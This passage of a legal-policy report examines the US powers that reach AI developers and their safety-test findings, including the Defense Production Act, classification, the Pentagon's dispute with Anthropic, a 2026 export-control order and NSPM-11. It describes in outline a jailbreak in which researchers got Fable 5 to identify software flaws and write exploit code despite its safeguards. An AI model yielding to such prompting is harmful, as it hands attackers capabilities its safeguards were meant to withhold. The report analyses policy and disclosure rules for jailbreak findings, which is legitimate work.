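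| Classification, mainly under Executive Order 13526 | Who may see or publish government information | The government must own, produce or control the information | The NSA's benchmark of AI hacking ability |

### Demands for information and priority orders

The Defense Production Act comes closest to a power to demand findings. It lets the president require reports, inspect a company's records and take sworn testimony, and wilful refusal is a crime. In October 2023 President Biden relied on it to order developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the power comes from the statute, so a later president could use it again.

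The Act has a weak purpose limit of its own. Officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin. They may not disclose information that a company provides and asks to keep confidential, unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. These rules restrict disclosure more than use, so they would not clearly stop an operational unit from studying a jailbreak that another department had obtained.

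The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that a separate part of the Act lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them first. It is unclear whether such an order could make a developer supply a model on terms it had rejected. Commerce Department rules generally let a supplier turn down an order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale, but the department can direct otherwise. A developer that already gives government testers a version without safeguards would find it harder to argue that it does not supply such a model.

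The government cannot use the Act to seize a model outright. Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining powers have also lapsed at times, most recently in October and November 2025. Most were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration was still turning to the Act in late October to raise fuel production, so Congress has presumably extended it.

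### Secrecy orders and classification

Other powers stop a developer from telling anyone what it knows. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, a defence agency can have the patent office bar an inventor from disclosing an invention, even one the government did not pay for. The order lasts up to a year, and the agency can renew it. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received such an order for an encryption device he had tried to patent. The government withdrew it within weeks, after public protests. A developer can avoid the Act by not seeking a patent on its test methods, and the Act does not cover a flaw found in someone else's router, because a flaw is not an invention.

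Classification depends on who holds the information. Officials can classify a CAISI tester's notes on a model because the government produced them, but they normally cannot classify notes on the same model by the developer's engineers. Information about nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts much of it from the moment somebody creates it, even in a private company. A model's answer to a test question about nuclear weapons could therefore be secret before any official has read it.

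If officials classified the 14 router files, a clause requiring CAISI to report flaws to manufacturers would conflict with the secrecy rules, and CAISI's staff could go to prison for following the clause. The developer could reduce this risk by reporting the flaws itself before the government writes its own account of them.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows what can happen when a company refuses to drop a limit. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the company's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms and allowed offensive cyber operations, but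 they still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the department was running it.

In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked to replace the restrictions with a right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance existing law had not anticipated. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it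 provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation came on March 3. It was based on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract wording.

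#### The conflicting rulings

The department had used two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The California court heard the case about section 3252, a procurement law for sensitive military systems. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door into its deployed models. It conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

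Challenges under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go to the D.C. Circuit. In April that court refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing a contained financial loss for one company against judges managing how the military gets AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier could be reason enough for the designation (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Those two judges formed the majority when the court upheld the designation by two votes to one on September 25 (D.C. Circuit, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). They found that the department had "ample support" for seeing a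 security risk in Claude (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand. Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors is unlawful, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. On October 13 Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

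### The June 2026 export-control order

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The researchers' report reached the government.

Accounts of what happened next differ. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official says Anthropic did not take the government's concerns seriously. A source close to the company says officials asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem.

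On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use either model. The requirement applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Commerce often sends private letters of this kind to chip companies that sell to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the letter is legally new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that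 letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export, and a bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still before Congress.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and both models were back online on July 1. One of Anthropic's customers had sued to overturn the order, but a court had little time to review it in 18 days.

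Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger had been small. All the other models the company tried on the same tasks could produce the exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. The announcement also promised the government expanded early access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and advance copies of the company's reports on misuse. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much of it resulted from the order.

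### How far these cases bear on test findings

Both cases concern products rather than safety findings. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude in its operations, and Commerce wanted to control who could use two released models. A supply-chain designation could not have forced Anthropic to hand over a jailbreak. Even a complete victory over the Pentagon would not have prevented offensive use of the 14 router flaws, because Anthropic's terms already allowed offensive cyber operations.

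The Pentagon dispute matters for findings mainly because it might deter developers from insisting on use clauses in testing agreements. They could reasonably fear losing other government contracts. In court, Anthropic presented evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and a smaller developer might not survive such losses. Yet the government kept discussing Mythos with Anthropic throughout the dispute, and the NSA kept using it. So a government that punishes a company for its terms may still want its models badly enough to negotiate.

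The export order is more relevant because it began with a finding. Amazon's researchers discovered a weakness in a safeguard, and officials used it to restrict the whole product. Whether this was a secondary use depends on the terms under which Amazon shared the report, which are not public. Amazon said only that governments often ask it for advice about security risks and that it does not disclose the details.

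The specimen clause, which bans break-ins, would not have helped Anthropic. Banning regulatory use of test findings would go too far, since one purpose of testing is to let a government act when a model is dangerous. A developer could more reasonably ask to see the evidence and have two days to respond before officials restrict a model, unless someone is already using the flaw to cause serious harm.

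A shared measure of severity would also help. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. Without a shared measure, a researcher who finds a minor jailbreak cannot predict whether reporting it will lead to the developer getting a request for a patch or an order to withdraw the model, and so may not report it.

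### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

On June 5, a week before the export order, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. Agencies must now ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that their staff depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely consider this a response to Anthropic.

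The memorandum targets the ability to stop a system, which a written promise does not give a company. Anthropic could therefore argue that its two contractual bans were compatible with the text. Officials could answer that such bans conflict with another of the memorandum's policies, which is to make the most advanced models available to national security staff without delay.

The memorandum treats testing more leniently. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires it, and the memorandum lists "test and evaluation arrangements" and the sharing of threat intelligence as possible grounds. An agency could then keep testing a company's models after it had stopped buying the company's products. A copy lent to CAISI for 30 days is also hard to describe as a system that soldiers depend on, so a developer has a fair argument for keeping an off switch during a test,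 even if it has to give one up when it sells the same model to the military.

The memorandum also disadvantages developers by requiring defence and intelligence agencies to set up joint exchanges of AI data and models for the tasks they have in common. If a successful test prompt entered such an exchange, staff in many agencies could read it, and the memorandum does not limit the purposes for which they could use it.

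The memorandum keeps several safeguards. National security agencies may not use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for civil liberties, and agencies must test systems for security and reliability. The Pentagon had 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) calls the language on civil liberties "lip service". The criticism is harsh, but a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. None of the safeguards covers what agencies do with a company's findings.

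### The case for leaving limits to elected officials

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues more carefully that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but cannot build its product into military systems and then keep a private veto over lawful operations. He thinks officials who answer to the public should set the terms of war.

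The argument is even stronger in practical terms. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the department could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of their limits. No commander would want a mission to depend on whether an executive answered the phone. Anthropic accepted much of this, saying that the department makes military decisions and that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

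The argument is somewhat weaker for testing, because an NSA evaluator reads a jailbreak outside combat, and officials have time to negotiate terms before the test begins.

Congress is elected too, and it has not decided how agencies may use AI test findings. A demand for "all lawful uses" leaves the limits to existing law, most of which Congress wrote before such findings existed. Thayer's principle is therefore a good reason for Congress to write the limits, but a weaker reason for having none until it does.

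### How a wartime law opened the census

In an emergency, Congress may remove even a limit that it has written into law, as it did with the American census. By 1940 a statute required the Census Bureau to keep people's answers confidential, and President Franklin Roosevelt's proclamation for that year's count promised that nobody could be harmed by answering. In March 1942, less than four months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give census records to any agency for use in the war. The change applied to answers that people had already given under Roosevelt's promise.

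The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson used archives to reconstruct a wartime disclosure by the US Census Bureau. In August 1943 the Treasury secretary asked for the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, on behalf of the Secret Service, which was investigating a reported threat to the president. The bureau supplied details of 79 people in about a week. The Second War Powers Act of 1942 had made such disclosures legal, and the request had a plausible security purpose. But the public did not learn of it for more than sixty years, and the bureau had long maintained that it released no such information.

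The bureau did greater harm with information that the confidentiality law had never protected. In early 1942 it gave the Army counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, in some places by city block. The counts included no names, but the Army used them to help plan the forced removal of more than 110,000 people from the West Coast. A limit that covers the 14 router files but not the statement that "many hospitals use a vulnerable model" could allow similar harm.

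The 1942 exception expired in 1947, and the old confidentiality rule returned. After September 11, 2001, the Patriot Act let the attorney general seek a court order for confidential education statistics in terrorism cases, but in 2010 the Justice Department told Congress that the Act did not override census confidentiality. The legal protection has held for most of the past century, but it failed during the Second World War, when the country feared some of the people whose answers it covered.

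### What still binds the government

A statute can stop an agency from dropping a limit on its own. The bureau's promise held in 1942 until Congress voted to lift it, whereas a president can rescind a memorandum such as NSPM-11 in a day. But no law can protect a record from every later law. Deletion is a stronger safeguard, because the bureau could not have handed over names it no longer had. A developer should therefore care at least as much about when CAISI destroys the router files as about the uses it permits until then.

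Courts can undo unlawful punishment, but slowly. Anthropic waited almost six months to win in California and then lost in Washington. Judges also have less power over export controls, because Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the law normally used to challenge agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution, but an order that lasts 18 days may harm the company before any judge rules.

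Developers keep more power to withhold cooperation than the table of statutes suggests. The government can demand existing records, but it would struggle to compel the help that makes a test useful, such as engineers volunteering what they suspect is wrong with a safeguard. Losing that help would matter less to the government if it could easily replace the developer's model.

A developer can enforce limits technically, without relying on anyone's promise, only while it hosts the model. If a priority order forbade it to cut off testers, it would at least know that the terms had changed and could go to court. By contrast, Anthropic would not have known if the Pentagon had ignored both of the company's limits when using the model in the department's own systems.
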